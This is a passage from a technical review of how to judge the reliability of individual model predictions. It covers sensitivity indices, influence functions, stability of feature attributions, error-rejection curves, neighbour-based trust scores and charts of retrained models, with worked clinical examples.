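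If age and the marker vary independently, age contributes (0.05 × 10)² = 0.25 to the variance of the sum inside the example model's sigmoid, and the marker contributes (0.8 × 0.5)² = 0.16. Dividing each by the total of 0.41 gives indices of 0.61 for age and 0.39 for the marker. The indices add up to 1 because neither input changes the other's effect on the sum.

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.8 to patients who are over 60 or have a marker above 1, but not both, and 0.2 to everyone else. If each condition independently holds for half of the patients, the average prediction is 0.5 for the over-60s and 0.5 for the rest, so age has a first-order index of zero. The marker does too, because all the variance comes from the interaction between the two inputs. An input's *total* index is the share of variance that remains on average once we know every other input, so it includes interactions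 and is 1 for both age and the marker.

A one-at-a-time test on a single patient would miss this. Testing a 50-year-old would show that raising the marker from 0.9 to 1.1 adds 0.6 to the probability, but not that the same rise subtracts 0.6 for a 70-year-old.

Sobol indices describe a population because both variances are computed over a distribution of patients. If a clinic saw only patients close to 60, with a standard deviation of one year, the index for age would fall from 0.61 to about 0.02, even though the example patient's probability and the model's response to each extra year would be the same. A developer can make the index relevant to one patient by computing the variances over the plausible errors in that patient's data instead. If the age is certain and the marker is uncertain, the marker's index is 1, so the marker test is the one to repeat. When inputs are correlated, the indices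 no longer divide the variance cleanly and are harder to interpret.

### Sensitivity to a training example

A prediction also depends on the patients in the training data. The direct way to measure one patient's effect is to delete their record, retrain the model and compare the predictions. Doing this for every patient would take one retraining per patient. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang brought from robust statistics to machine learning in 2017, estimate the effect without retraining.

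For a training set of n patients, the estimated change in the prediction f(x) after deleting patient z is

(1/n) × ∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z).

Here ∇ℓ(z) is the slope of the loss for patient z with respect to the model's parameters. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which measures how strongly the data constrain the parameters. ∇f(x) is how strongly the new patient's prediction responds to changes in the parameters. *Not All Instances Are Equally Valuable* (2025) gives the formula for slightly increasing an example's weight, so its sign is reversed.

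The simplest model predicts the same probability for everyone. If 45 of 100 training patients had the outcome and we fit the model by least squares, it predicts 0.45. Deleting one patient who had the outcome changes the prediction to 44/99, a fall of 0.0056. The formula estimates a fall of (1 − 0.45)/100 = 0.0055.

*Under the Influence* (2026) notes that most recent work applies the method to the loss on a new case instead of to the prediction. That would not help the doctor, because calculating the loss requires knowing the patient's outcome.

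The approximation is much less reliable for neural networks. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) reviews several reasons. The derivation assumes that training has reached the best possible parameters, but developers usually stop earlier. It also assumes that retraining starts from the final parameters, whereas real retraining starts from scratch. Finally, the approximation adds up the effects of individual examples, which can misestimate the effect of removing a group. If two patients have nearly identical records, deleting either one may barely change the prediction, while deleting both changes it a lot.

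Even the exact effect of removing a training example may be hard to detect. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) trained small neural networks on data about concrete, leaving out one example at a time and varying the random seed. Predictions varied so much between seeds that the estimated and actual effects of removing an example were almost uncorrelated. The correlation rose only after averaging over many seeds. The estimates came from a method that follows training step by step, but the noise would affect influence functions too. A display that listed "the past patients behind this prediction" could therefore name different patients after every training run.

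### A sensitive input need not be a cause

Like a counterfactual, the curve doesn't show what would happen if the doctor lowered the marker with a drug, because it compares predictions for patients who arrive with different levels. Suppose inflammation raises both the marker and the risk of illness. A drug that removed the marker from the blood but didn't reduce the inflammation would lower the prediction without making the patient any less ill.

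Past treatment can distort the curve further. If the hospital had treated everyone with a marker above 2, and the treatment worked, high levels might appear harmless in the training data. The model would be accurate for patients given the usual care, but withholding treatment because of its low predictions would be dangerous. A randomised trial of the drug could answer the doctor's question, but a more precise curve could not. *Signed Evidence Flow* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) likewise warns against reading an input's contribution to a prediction as a causal effect without separate causal assumptions.

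### Why explanations need their own check

Many systems show a *feature attribution*, a list or bar chart of how much each input contributed to the prediction. Two common methods are SHAP and LIME. SHAP takes the difference between the case's prediction and the average prediction, and divides it among the inputs. LIME makes random variations of the case and fits a simple linear model to the predictions for those variations.

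The attribution can change while the prediction stays the same. Suppose the example model also used a second blood test that almost duplicated the first. One training run might put the whole weight of 0.8 on the first test, and another might put it on the second. Both models would give the patient about 0.45 and lead to the same decision, but users would see a different test listed as the reason. The flip rate and the interval width would not reflect this difference.

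Opoku and Banahene measure *sign stability*, the share of retrained models or slightly altered versions of a case in which an input still pushes the prediction in the same direction. A low value matters little when the input's contribution is small. For example, if the average patient has a marker level of 1.02, our patient's level of 1.0 contributes −0.016 to the sum, and a laboratory error with a standard deviation of 0.2 reverses the sign 46% of the time. Opoku and Banahene therefore weight each input's sign stability by the size of its contribution when they combine the results.

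### The Credibility Index via Explanation Stability

Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, proposed an index that also considers how much the attributions change. By "stability" they mean steadiness under small input errors, with the trained model held fixed. The steps are:

1. Calculate the attributions for the case and rank the inputs by absolute size.
2. Give each input a weight proportional to 1/rank, so that the top input counts twice as much as the second.
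3. Make 20 copies of the case, adding random noise of 3% to each numerical input.
4. Recalculate the attributions for every copy and find the average weighted change.
5. Divide this by the weighted size of the original attributions and subtract the result from 1. If the answer is negative, use 0.

In symbols, with φ_j for the original attributions, φ′_j for those of a noisy copy and w_j for the weights,

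CIES = max(0, 1 − average of Σ w_j|φ_j − φ′_j| / Σ w_j|φ_j|).

They tested four types of model on three datasets, covering customers leaving a telephone company, German credit applicants, and employees leaving a firm. They trained each model on the original data and again after applying SMOTE, which adds artificial examples of the rarer outcome. The table gives average scores for 100 cases with SHAP. The last column gives the share of variance, based on ranks, that these scores have in common with a simpler measure, how little the predicted probability changes under the same noise.

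| Model | Customers | Credit | Employees | Employees, SMOTE | Shared with prediction stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.954 | 0.973 | 0.936 | 0.772 | 52% |
| CatBoost | 0.903 | 0.969 | 0.961 | 0.867 | 15% |
| LightGBM | 0.879 | 0.930 | 0.936 | 0.700 | 11% |
| XGBoost | 0.848 | 0.894 | 0.808 | 0.761 | 20% |

The most useful result comes from the employee data, where SMOTE raised the random forest's F1 score from 0.172 to 0.333 but made its explanations much less stable. The F1 score measures how well a model finds the rarer outcome. Averages also hide bad cases. After SMOTE, LightGBM predicted correctly for 87% of employees, but the index for individual employees ranged from 0 to 0.89.

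For the random forest, checking how much the prediction moves would be a simpler way to get about half of what the index measures. For the other models, this check would miss 80% to 89%, which Văduva and colleagues treat as information about the explanations. Some of it probably is, but some must be chance, because each score uses only 20 noisy copies. Some also comes from the division in step 5, which lowers the score of any case with small attributions.

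They also claim that weighting the index by rank makes it better at distinguishing between models, but their statistical test shows only that the weighted and unweighted versions give different scores. The unweighted version separates the models more, with a gap of 0.133 between the best and worst averages, compared with 0.079 for the weighted version.

The noise is a more serious weakness, because the algorithm adds it after rescaling the inputs. If rescaling sets each average to zero, as is usual, 3% noise means 3% of an input's distance from its average. If the average marker were 1.2, the example patient's marker would receive noise with a standard deviation of 0.006, although the laboratory's error is 0.2. Any linear model with only numerical inputs would also score about 0.976 for every patient, whatever its weights, because the noise would change each attribution by the same percentage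 on average.

The index also depends on the explanation method. For LightGBM on the original employee data, it was 0.936 with SHAP but 0.524 with LIME. A hospital would therefore need to check the combination of model and explanation method that its doctors see.

### The most important word in a text

In *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations for text classification stay the same when the text is altered. They removed each word in turn and treated the one whose removal most reduced the model's confidence in its original answer as the most important. They then altered the text with typing errors, deleted words, changed word order, synonyms, or a translation into German and back, and checked whether the same word was still the most important. They made 64,800 comparisons, covering six models, three collections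 of texts, and 18 kinds and strengths of alteration.

The *top-word flip rate* is the share of comparisons in which the top word changed. It concerns one trained model, unlike the flip rate for retrained models.

| Model | Parameters | All texts | Predicted class unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 110 million | 0.475 | 0.471 |
| RoBERTa | 125 million | 0.465 | 0.465 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 7 billion | 0.147 | 0.125 |
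| Llama-3.1 | 8 billion | 0.150 | 0.133 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 14 billion | 0.119 | 0.105 |
| Llama-3.1 | 70 billion | 0.083 | 0.075 |

BERT and RoBERTa are encoders, which process a whole text at once, and the others are decoders, which generate text word by word. Encoders average 0.470 and decoders average 0.125. The last column matters more to someone reading an explanation. For BERT, the highlighted word changed almost as often when the prediction stayed the same, so a steady prediction is little evidence that its explanation is steady.

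It is unclear whether the difference comes from the type of model or its size. The smallest decoder has more than fifty times as many parameters as either encoder, and among the decoders the rate fell as size increased. Ties could also make the decoders look steadier than they are. If a model is so confident that removing any single word leaves its probability unchanged, all the words tie for first place. Zhang and colleagues break ties by a fixed rule, such as choosing the leftmost word, which would often select the same uninformative word before and after an alteration. They check that changed predictions do not explain the result, but this does not rule out ties.

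Deleting words changed the top word, the one the explanation ranked highest, in 83% of cases for encoders and 20% for decoders. Some of these changes were correct, because a good explanation has to change when its top word is deleted. Synonyms and translation changed the top word in only 2% to 3% of cases for both types. The alterations used to test stability therefore have to match the errors that users make.

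### Showing or suppressing uncertain inputs

If an input is uncertain, its attribution is uncertain too. Wang, Zhang and Lim (2021), in *Show or Suppress?*, an early experiment on this problem, compared two ways of dealing with it. The display can *show* the uncertainty beside each attribution, or it can *suppress* attributions to uncertain inputs and shift the credit to others. To suppress them, the researchers fitted LIME's linear model by minimising

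(misfit to the model's predictions) + λ × Σ (σ_j w_j)²,

where w_j is an input's weight in the explanation, σ_j is the standard deviation of its error and λ controls the strength of suppression. In one example this reduced the contribution of a wine's alcohol content from +2.5 to +1.3 points.

Participants acted as quality inspectors who accepted or rejected wines. A model predicted a quality score from 0 to 100 using five chemical measurements, two of them uncertain, and wines above 50 were acceptable. The study compared five displays: no explanation, ordinary attributions, attributions with uncertainty, suppressed attributions, and suppressed attributions with their remaining uncertainty. Each person used two of the displays and judged 15 wines with each. The analysis covered 131 people recruited online.

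Showing the uncertainty slowed people down from 15.3 to 18.3 seconds per wine and did not significantly improve their decisions. Suppression raised the number of correct decisions out of 15 from about 12.6 with ordinary attributions to 13.9. Average trust rose from 1.35 to 1.92, on a scale where 1 meant "slightly agree" and 2 meant "agree" that the system was trustworthy. When people saw suppressed attributions together with the remaining uncertainty, trust rose by a similar amount, but the gain in correct decisions was not significant.

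The experiment cannot show whether suppression helps people rely on a model appropriately, because every prediction the model made was on the correct side of 50. Anyone who always followed the model would have scored 15 out of 15, so any display that encouraged agreement would have seemed to improve decisions. Wang and colleagues deliberately left incorrect predictions for later work.

Suppression could be harmful when the model is wrong. It changed the explanation and made the displayed score look less uncertain, but the model stayed just as sensitive to an error in the alcohol measurement. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch. They also describe a way to train the model to depend less on uncertain inputs, but they did not test it with users because it would have changed the predictions.

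Interviews with 12 other people showed two ways users can misread the extra numbers. One person became less certain about a wine after seeing the uncertainty of each attribution, although these figures only broke down the overall uncertainty already on the screen. Another expected a low level of vinegar taint to improve the wine, but the display gave it a contribution of −0.1 with an uncertainty of 1.0. She used that range to justify adding a full point to her own estimate.

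## Whether the metrics pick out wrong predictions

A doctor who learns that a prediction is unstable or fragile may suspect it is wrong. We can use past cases with known outcomes to check whether that suspicion is justified.

### Error rates among accepted predictions

Suppose a model is wrong on 100 of 1,000 test cases. We sort the cases by the metric, from most to least reliable, accept those above a cutoff and leave the rest to a person. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of identifying molecules from mass spectra, uses the standard terms *coverage* for the share of cases accepted and *selective risk* for the average loss among them, which here is their error rate. As we move the cutoff down the list, we can plot selective risk against coverage to get a curve. Many authors instead plot accuracy against the share rejected, which gives the same information.

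If the bottom 200 cases contain 60 of the errors, the 800 accepted cases contain the other 40, and the error rate falls from 10% to 5%. A perfect metric would put all 100 errors at the bottom of the list, so the error rate would reach zero at a coverage of 90%. If the metric were unrelated to the errors, the error rate would stay near 10% at any coverage.

Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, which is the average accuracy over all levels of coverage. For this model, a useless metric has an area of 0.90 and a perfect one about 0.995, so a difference of 0.01 is not trivial. Areas are not comparable between models with different accuracies. The curve is noisy at low coverage, where one more error among 50 accepted cases lowers the accuracy by two percentage points. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025)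 calls such curves a coarse visual check that does not allow rigorous statistical comparison. Developers can partly fix this by resampling the test cases and reporting an interval for the difference between two areas.

### Comparison with the plain confidence score

A metric can pick out wrong predictions better than chance and still be useless to a hospital that already has a confidence score. Predictions close to 0.5 tend to be unstable and fragile, and they are often wrong even if the probabilities are perfect. Any metric related to closeness to the threshold will therefore pick out errors better than chance. In the example model, the straight-line distance to the decision boundary puts patients in the same order as the confidence score, so the two curves are identical. A metric has to improve on the confidence score to be worth computing, which for stability may mean refitting the model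 200 times.

Stability also misses a kind of error that the confidence score catches. Disagreement between refits reflects only epistemic uncertainty, while the confidence score mostly reflects aleatoric uncertainty. Even if every refit gave the example patient a probability of 0.45, "do not treat" would be wrong for 45% of such patients.

Some researchers separate the two kinds of uncertainty with entropy, which for a yes-or-no outcome is

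H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

and ranges from 0 when the outcome is certain to 1 when p = 0.5. They take the entropy of the refits' average prediction as total uncertainty, the average of the refits' entropies as the aleatoric part, and the difference as disagreement. For the ten refits of the example patient, these values are 0.997, 0.974 and 0.023. Disagreement is a tiny part of the total, although three of the ten refits would change the treatment.

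Detavernier and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*, compared such measures with the confidence score on 14 public data sets, including ones on credit applications and heart disease. They used two types of model, naive Bayes and generative forests. Naive Bayes multiplies the overall frequency of each class by the frequencies of the input values within that class. A generative forest is related to the random forest but also models how common each combination of inputs is.

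They also tested a metric they call robustness, but it involves changing the trained model rather than the input, so we call it *parameter tolerance*. Each probability distribution p inside the model is replaced with (1 − δ)p + δq, where q can be any distribution. The parameter tolerance is the smallest δ at which some choice of q changes the prediction. For a model that consists only of the probabilities 0.55 for "no event" and 0.45 for "event", the worst q puts all the probability on "event". The prediction changes when 0.55(1 − δ) = 0.45(1 − δ) + δ, which gives δ ≈ 0.09.

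The table gives the area under the curve averaged over the 14 data sets, and the number of data sets on which each measure had a larger area than the confidence score.

| Cases ranked by | Naive Bayes, area | Naive Bayes, wins | Forest, area | Forest, wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score of one model | 0.893 | – | 0.847 | – |
| Entropy of ten refits' average prediction | 0.896 | 7 | 0.879 | 12 |
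| Disagreement between ten refits | 0.880 | 3 | 0.886 | 10 |
| Parameter tolerance | 0.887 | 8 | 0.896 | 12 |

For naive Bayes, disagreement did worse than the confidence score on 11 of the 14 data sets. Averaging the refits' probabilities helped slightly, but using the refits only to measure disagreement did not. Parameter tolerance won more often than it lost, but its losses were larger, so its average area was smaller.

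The good results for disagreement and tolerance on the forests are weaker evidence than they look, because the forests' confidence scores were easy to beat. *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests* (2026), a follow-up by Detavernier and De Bock with 11 data sets, reports accuracy at fixed levels of coverage. When they accepted the 75% of predictions with the highest confidence, the forests were right about 85% of the time. When they accepted only the top 10%, accuracy fell to about 81%, so the highest confidence scores were misleading. The 10% of predictions with the least disagreement were right 92% of the time, and the 10% with the most tolerance about 90%. Detavernier and De Bock do not name a best measure because the ranking changes with the model and the coverage.

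The experiments give limited evidence about stability. Ten refits give only a rough estimate of disagreement, which puts stability at a disadvantage against the other metrics. The smallest data set has 148 cases, with only about 60 available for testing, and the main comparison has no confidence intervals. *Robustness and uncertainty* (2025), an earlier comparison with naive Bayes, also found that no metric was clearly best across data sets.

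The case for the additional metrics is stronger when data is poor. Detavernier and De Bock also trained naive Bayes on only 50 cases and replaced about a fifth of the input values with wrong ones. Disagreement then beat the confidence score on 9 of the 14 data sets, up from 3, and parameter tolerance beat it on 12, up from 8. This was to be expected, because there was more epistemic uncertainty to detect. A hospital with few patients, or with data collected elsewhere, therefore has more to gain from these metrics than one with plenty of its own data.

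They also combined the rankings, using a weighted average of each case's positions, and concluded that the combination did better in most cases. That count includes ties in which one measure had all the weight. The combination with parameter tolerance was better than both its components on only four data sets for naive Bayes and two for the forests.

Some methods measure disagreement with less computation than retraining, but they must also be tested on whether they pick out wrong predictions. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) uses versions of a network saved during training and rejects a case if a late version still disagreed with the final prediction. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) compares copies of a small language model that store its numbers with different precision. When the smallest model answered only the 80% of questions with the least disagreement between copies, it was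 right on 53.8% of them, compared with 53.7% when the questions were ranked by the entropy of the ordinary probabilities. The kind of change matters, as ranking the questions by disagreement after reordering the answer options gave 55.9%.

### What a flag is worth

Finding errors helps only if someone can correct them. In the example with 1,000 cases, the metric flags 200 cases that contain 60 of the 100 errors. The model is right on 760 of the 800 accepted cases and 140 of the flagged ones, or 900 in total. If reviewers decide the flagged cases instead and are right on 80% of them, they get 160 right and the total rises to 920. If they are right on only 65%, the total falls to 890.

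The change in the number of correct decisions is

flagged cases × (reviewers' accuracy − model's accuracy on flagged cases).

Reviewers break even when their accuracy on the flagged cases equals the model's, here 140/200 = 70%. The model's overall accuracy of 90% doesn't affect this threshold. Reviewers who are less accurate than the model on average can still improve the result if the metric selects cases on which the model does badly. If the 200 cases were a random sample, the model would be right on about 180 of them (90%), and the reviewers would need to be right on more than that to improve the result.

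We can use the same formula to decide whether a metric is worth its cost. Suppose the confidence score would have flagged 200 cases with 55 errors. Reviewers with an accuracy of 80% would raise the total number of correct decisions to 915, so the better metric adds only five per 1,000 cases. A hospital might reasonably prefer to spend the money on better reviewers, since each percentage point of reviewer accuracy adds two correct decisions.

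The hospital has to measure the reviewers' accuracy on the flagged cases. Borderline patients are often difficult for doctors too, so someone who is right on 85% of all cases may be right on only 65% of these. In the paraphrase task of Banerjee and colleagues, the ensemble was wrong on 36% of the cases it referred, so reviewers would have needed an accuracy above 64% to improve on the ensemble, and guessing would have added errors. The calculation also treats all errors as equally harmful. If a missed illness is much worse than an unnecessary treatment, the hospital should give it more weight.

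### Stable, robust and wrong

In the example, 40 errors remain among the accepted cases. Some are due to chance. A better model or better data could prevent others, but more retraining would not reveal them.

One such cause is a bias that all the training data shares, such as hospital records that miss the outcome in young patients. If the test cases come from the same records, the error curve will not show this bias either, because the wrong predictions match the wrong outcomes in the records and count as correct.

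An isolated recording error can instead make a correct prediction count as wrong. If someone entered "ill" for a healthy patient, for example, all the models may agree on "well". With 2% of outcomes wrongly recorded, up to 16 of the 40 errors among the 800 accepted cases could be of this kind. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) defines an outlier as a case whose recorded outcome none of the good models can predict. In the training data, such cases can also make the models disagree about similar patients, so Haghighat and colleagues correct them to reduce multiplicity.

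Zhang, Ye and Zha (2026), in *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data*, measured how common stable errors are. They tested language models that read a table and return a probability for each possible answer, without being fitted to the data in question. They sent every request in its original form and in versions with the same content, for instance with the columns reordered or the row written as sentences. They counted a decision as stable if no such change to the table reversed it.

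Stable but wrong decisions made up 17% to 23% of all decisions when these models classified rows or looked for anomalies, and 4% to 5% when they checked claims about a table. Zhang, Ye and Zha point out that no signal of instability can reveal these errors. In row classification, the confidence score separated decisions that a rewrite changed from those it did not with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.87, but it separated wrong decisions from right ones with an AUROC of only 0.59 to 0.74, where 0.5 is chance. A developer who validates a metric by how well it predicts such changes can therefore greatly overestimate how well it finds errors.

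Predictions can also be stable and wrong because the case is unlike the training data. For a 95-year-old with a marker level of 6, the example model gives a probability of 0.996. The patient is almost nine standard deviations from the decision boundary, and models of the same form trained on plentiful data would make similar predictions. But if nobody in the training data was over 80 or had a marker level above 3, the prediction relies entirely on the assumption that the formula still holds far outside that range.

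### Support from similar training cases

A direct way to find such cases is to check whether the training data contains similar ones and what happened to them. In 2018, Jiang, Kim and colleagues proposed the Trust Score for classifiers. It divides a case's distance to the nearest training cases of any other class by its distance to the nearest cases of the predicted class. If the nearest well patient is 0.4 standard deviations away and the nearest ill patient is 0.8 away, the prediction "well" scores 0.8/0.4 = 2 and the prediction "ill" scores 0.5. However, distances of 4 and 8 give the same ratio, so the score alone cannot identify a patient who is far from everyone in the training data.

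de Bie, Lucic and Haned (2021), in *To Trust or Not to Trust a Regressor*, extended the idea to numerical predictions and included the distance itself. Their score, RETRO, works as follows:

1. Remove the 10% of training cases on which the model has the largest errors.
2. If there are more than 15 inputs, use a small neural network to compress them to 10.
3. Find the K remaining training cases closest to the new case.
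4. Calculate d₁, the average distance to these neighbours.
5. Calculate d₂, the absolute difference between the prediction and the neighbours' average actual outcome.
6. Combine the two: R = −(β d₁ + (1 − β) d₂), with β = 0.5 by default.

A score near zero means the new case has close neighbours whose outcomes were similar to the prediction. Suppose a model predicts a hospital stay of 6 days, and the neighbours are 0.4 standard deviations away and stayed for 9 days, on average. Then R = −(0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 3) = −1.7. If we measured the stay in hours, the outcome difference d₂ would be 72 and R would be −36.2, of which the input distance d₁ would contribute only 0.2. The developer therefore has to put outcomes and inputs on comparable scales. De Bie and colleagues can also rescale R to run from 0 to 1, but this does not change the balance between its two parts.

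Tests of RETRO combined 13 data sets with nine kinds of model, giving 117 settings. The score correlated negatively with the size of the error in every setting, as intended. The mean correlation was −0.561, leaving out one setting in which the model did not fail as planned. The score worked less well for tree-based models. For random forests, the correlation averaged −0.393 under distribution shift, when the test cases differed systematically from the training data. Trees can only predict values within the range of the training outcomes, which limits d₂.

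The mean is weak evidence about ordinary use, because de Bie and colleagues designed all 117 settings to make the model fail. They changed the test data, let the model memorise its training data or used a model that was too simple. For most data sets they changed the test data by adding roughly an input's maximum value to each case, a much larger shift than most hospitals will see. The settings with an overfitted Gaussian process, a model that interpolates between training cases, averaged −0.899, and without them the overall mean would be about −0.52. De Bie and colleagues also did not compare the metrics with a simpler measure of uncertainty. They cite a 2019 finding that the Trust Score detects errors from distribution shift better than other errors.

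The RETRO-VIZ display shows the reasons for a score. Each input and outcome has its own vertical axis, and each case is a line across the axes, red for the new case and blue for its neighbours. If the red line leaves the blue lines at an input, the case is unusual on that input. If it leaves them only at the outcome, the prediction disagrees with what happened in similar cases. In one example, the new shop is much larger than its neighbours and spends more on advertising, but its predicted sales are similar to theirs. A sales analyst could infer that the prediction is probably too low.

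The user study had 41 participants, all data scientists or analysts at the retailer where the method originated. They saw three pairs of plots without the scores and chose the more trustworthy prediction in each. Between 93% and 98% chose correctly. For three more plots, they had to explain why the prediction was or was not trustworthy, and 68% to 83% gave the expected reason.

But the RETRO score determined which answers counted as correct, so the study shows that analysts can read the score from the plot, not that they can spot wrong predictions. Participants did not have to decide whether to use a prediction, and no comparison group saw a different display. Some participants may also have misunderstood the plot. In the questionnaire, 63% agreed that it showed how accurate the prediction was, although de Bie and colleagues distinguish trustworthiness from correctness and warn that RETRO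 does not measure correctness. Only 34% thought the plot gave them everything they needed to judge a prediction.

### Telling users that an input is unfamiliar

Distance between raw images or sounds means little, so developers compare the network's internal values instead. Park, Awadalla and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, tested this on networks for skin lesions, lung sounds and Parkinson's disease. One of their detectors measures how far the internal values for a new input are from the typical values for each class in the training data.

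The skin network needed such a check because it classified every photograph of a face as a vascular lesion, and its accuracy fell from 92% to 74% on another collection of skin images. When set to accept 95% of familiar images, the detector rejected every face but only 10% of the images from the other collection. An alternative detector rejected 26% of them. The detectors were therefore much better at finding inputs that a person would also recognise as unsuitable than at finding subtle changes that a user would miss.

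Park and colleagues converted the detector's output into a "confidence score" from 0 to 100, which is not the probability that the prediction is right. They scaled it so that 95% of familiar inputs would score at least 90. With the first detector, about nine in ten of the other skin images would also have scored at least 90, although the network was right on only 74% of that collection.

They then showed results with and without this score to 192 members of the public. Each person saw 24 scenarios, rated their trust in the result and said whether they would make a medical decision based on it. High scores increased trust by more (0.475, on a scale where 1 is the maximum) than low scores reduced it (0.317). The effects on willingness to act were less than half as large (0.200 for high scores and 0.158 for low ones).

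Park and colleagues acknowledge that participants made hypothetical decisions about other people's data. Participants could also see or hear the input, so some may have distrusted a result because the picture was obviously wrong rather than because of the score. Park and colleagues suggest assigning scores at random to separate the two effects. The study did not measure whether people rejected wrong predictions on familiar inputs, for which the score would have been high.

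### A limit on the risk of instability

A case can also lack support because much of its own data is missing. Hanad, Acheli and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Remediation Impact Prediction for Black-Box Security Ratings*, use this to decide which predictions to accept. Their model imitates a commercial service that rates the security of an organisation's e-mail from 0 to 100, based on up to 40 checks. Not every check applies to every organisation. The method has four steps:

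1. Predict the score, then hide all but the 18 most widely applicable checks and predict it again. If the score moves by more than 2 points, label the prediction unstable.
2. Train a second model to estimate the probability of instability from which checks apply.
3. On separate calibration cases, find the cutoff for this probability that accepts the most cases while the upper 95% confidence bound on the share of unstable ones stays below a chosen limit α.
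4. Accept a new prediction only if its estimated probability of instability is below the cutoff.

The confidence bound makes strict limits hard to meet. If 3 of 50 accepted calibration cases are unstable, the observed share is 6% but the upper bound is 14.8%, which just meets a limit of 15%. A limit of 5% requires at least 59 accepted calibration cases, even if none are unstable. Hanad and colleagues found no usable cutoff for limits of 5% or 10%. They accepted 16.3% of the test cases with a limit of 15%, and 89.4% with a limit of 30%. When they counted only changes of more than 3 points as unstable, they accepted 78.8% with a limit of 10%.

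These results come from a single random split, and the percentages are consistent with a test set of only 104 cases. They are also hard to reconcile with an earlier experiment in the same paper, where hiding the same number of checks moved 69% of predictions by more than 2 points. If 69% of the test cases were unstable, at least 66% of the cases in any group containing 89.4% of the test set would be unstable, far above the 30% limit. The cases in the two experiments must therefore have differed considerably.

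The guarantee is that, with 95% confidence, at most a share α of accepted predictions would move by more than the chosen amount if those checks were hidden. It depends on new cases being exchangeable with the calibration cases (roughly, coming from the same population), so it can fail when organisations or security practices change. Trying many cutoffs on the same calibration cases and keeping the most lenient one can also reduce the confidence below 95%. The limit applies to accepted cases as a whole, so the share of unstable predictions can be much higher in a particular group.

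The guarantee does not cover whether a prediction is correct. Hanad and colleagues also predicted how much an organisation's score would rise if it adopted DMARC, a protection against forged e-mail. The accepted predictions were wrong by 6.9 points on average and the flagged ones by 9.4, so instability was related to error, but an accepted prediction could still be far off. For comparison, predictions of organisations' current scores were wrong by 0.8 points on average.

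A developer who wants to limit errors has to calibrate on cases with known outcomes. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) analyses one such method, which chooses a cutoff for the confidence score so that at most a share α of accepted predictions is wrong. The instability labels, by contrast, require only the model and the inputs. A hospital predicting ten-year risk could therefore check instability immediately but would have to wait ten years for the outcomes of its current patients.

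## How the metrics are drawn, and how people read the drawings

A developer checking a model wants to see which patients have unstable or fragile predictions, while a doctor wants to see one patient's prediction and what it means for the decision. They usually need different charts, even of the same refits.

### Charts of all cases

Riley and Collins designed the *prediction instability plot* for developers. Its horizontal axis shows the original model's prediction and its vertical axis shows the retrained models' predictions, so each patient appears as a column of dots. The example patient's column is at 0.45 on the horizontal axis and extends from 0.31 to 0.62 on the vertical axis. A dot lies on the diagonal when retraining doesn't change the prediction, so a developer can see at which levels of risk the dots are furthest from the diagonal.

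With 752 patients and 200 refits, such a plot has about 150,000 dots. Most of them overlap, and the few extreme ones get too much attention. The columns also look short near zero because a probability cannot be negative, but if a patient's predictions run from 0.01 to 0.03, the predicted risk can triple from one refit to another. Miller and Blume sort their simulated patients by true risk instead, and find that instability is concentrated at intermediate risks. A hospital cannot draw that version because nobody knows its patients' true risks.

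Sensitivity has similar overview charts. Bagais and Wojtusiak (2022), in *Dashboard for Machine Learning Models in Health Care*, put a model's accuracy, the importance of its inputs and a sensitivity analysis on one web page. They demonstrate it with a random forest that predicts heart disease. The user picks an input, such as age, and sees four charts:

- the distribution of ages among the patients;
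- the average prediction for the patients of each age;
- the average prediction if every patient were given that age;
- each patient's prediction before and after a change of one standard deviation in age.

The average prediction for 63-year-olds reflects everything else they have in common, while setting everyone's age to 63 shows how the model responds to age itself. Bagais and Wojtusiak describe the last chart as a check on small changes, such as two years. But one standard deviation of age is much more than two years, so the chart could make a model look more fragile than it is. They also call the average predictions "AUC", another name for the AUROC. A reader who knows the term might think a dip at age 60 means the model is less accurate for these patients, when it means their predicted risk is lower.

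Fifteen faculty members and graduate students evaluated the dashboard in an e-mail survey. Most thought the charts gave them a better understanding of the model than other methods they had used. Some wanted fewer charts, and there were two comments that the dashboard was not useful. The survey did not test whether anyone read the charts correctly. The dashboard shows only the model's overall behaviour, so a doctor could not use it for a particular patient. Prospector, an earlier system that Bagais and Wojtusiak discuss, lets the user select a patient, change an input and see how the prediction changes.

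Developers do not seem to ask for uncertainty first. When Chatzimparmpas and colleagues asked 27 respondents what they would like to see, five wanted everything, four wanted the importance of the inputs and four wanted the effect of the data on the output. One person mentioned decision boundaries and one mentioned uncertainty. In the questions with fixed answers, though, most gave the highest score to exploring "what-if" scenarios, a way of testing robustness. One respondent warned that people who use charts to steer the training may seek out the results they want. Almost all the respondents had studied computer science or a related field, so we can learn little from the survey about what doctors want.

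### Charts of the refits for one case

A *ridge plot* shows the refits' predictions for one patient as a smooth hill. The horizontal axis is the predicted probability, and the height shows how many refits gave roughly that probability. The plot can stack several hills, for example one for each type of model. It shows whether the refits agree, spread out or split into two groups. A higher hill means closer agreement, but someone new to the plot may think it means a higher risk. The smooth shape can also suggest more information than ten refits contain.

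An *interval* is simpler. For the example patient, a line from 0.33 to 0.61 covers the middle 95% of the predictions. It shows how far apart the refits' predictions are, but *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (2020) points out that intervals give only the two ends of a distribution. Readers cannot see whether most predictions are in the middle or near one end.

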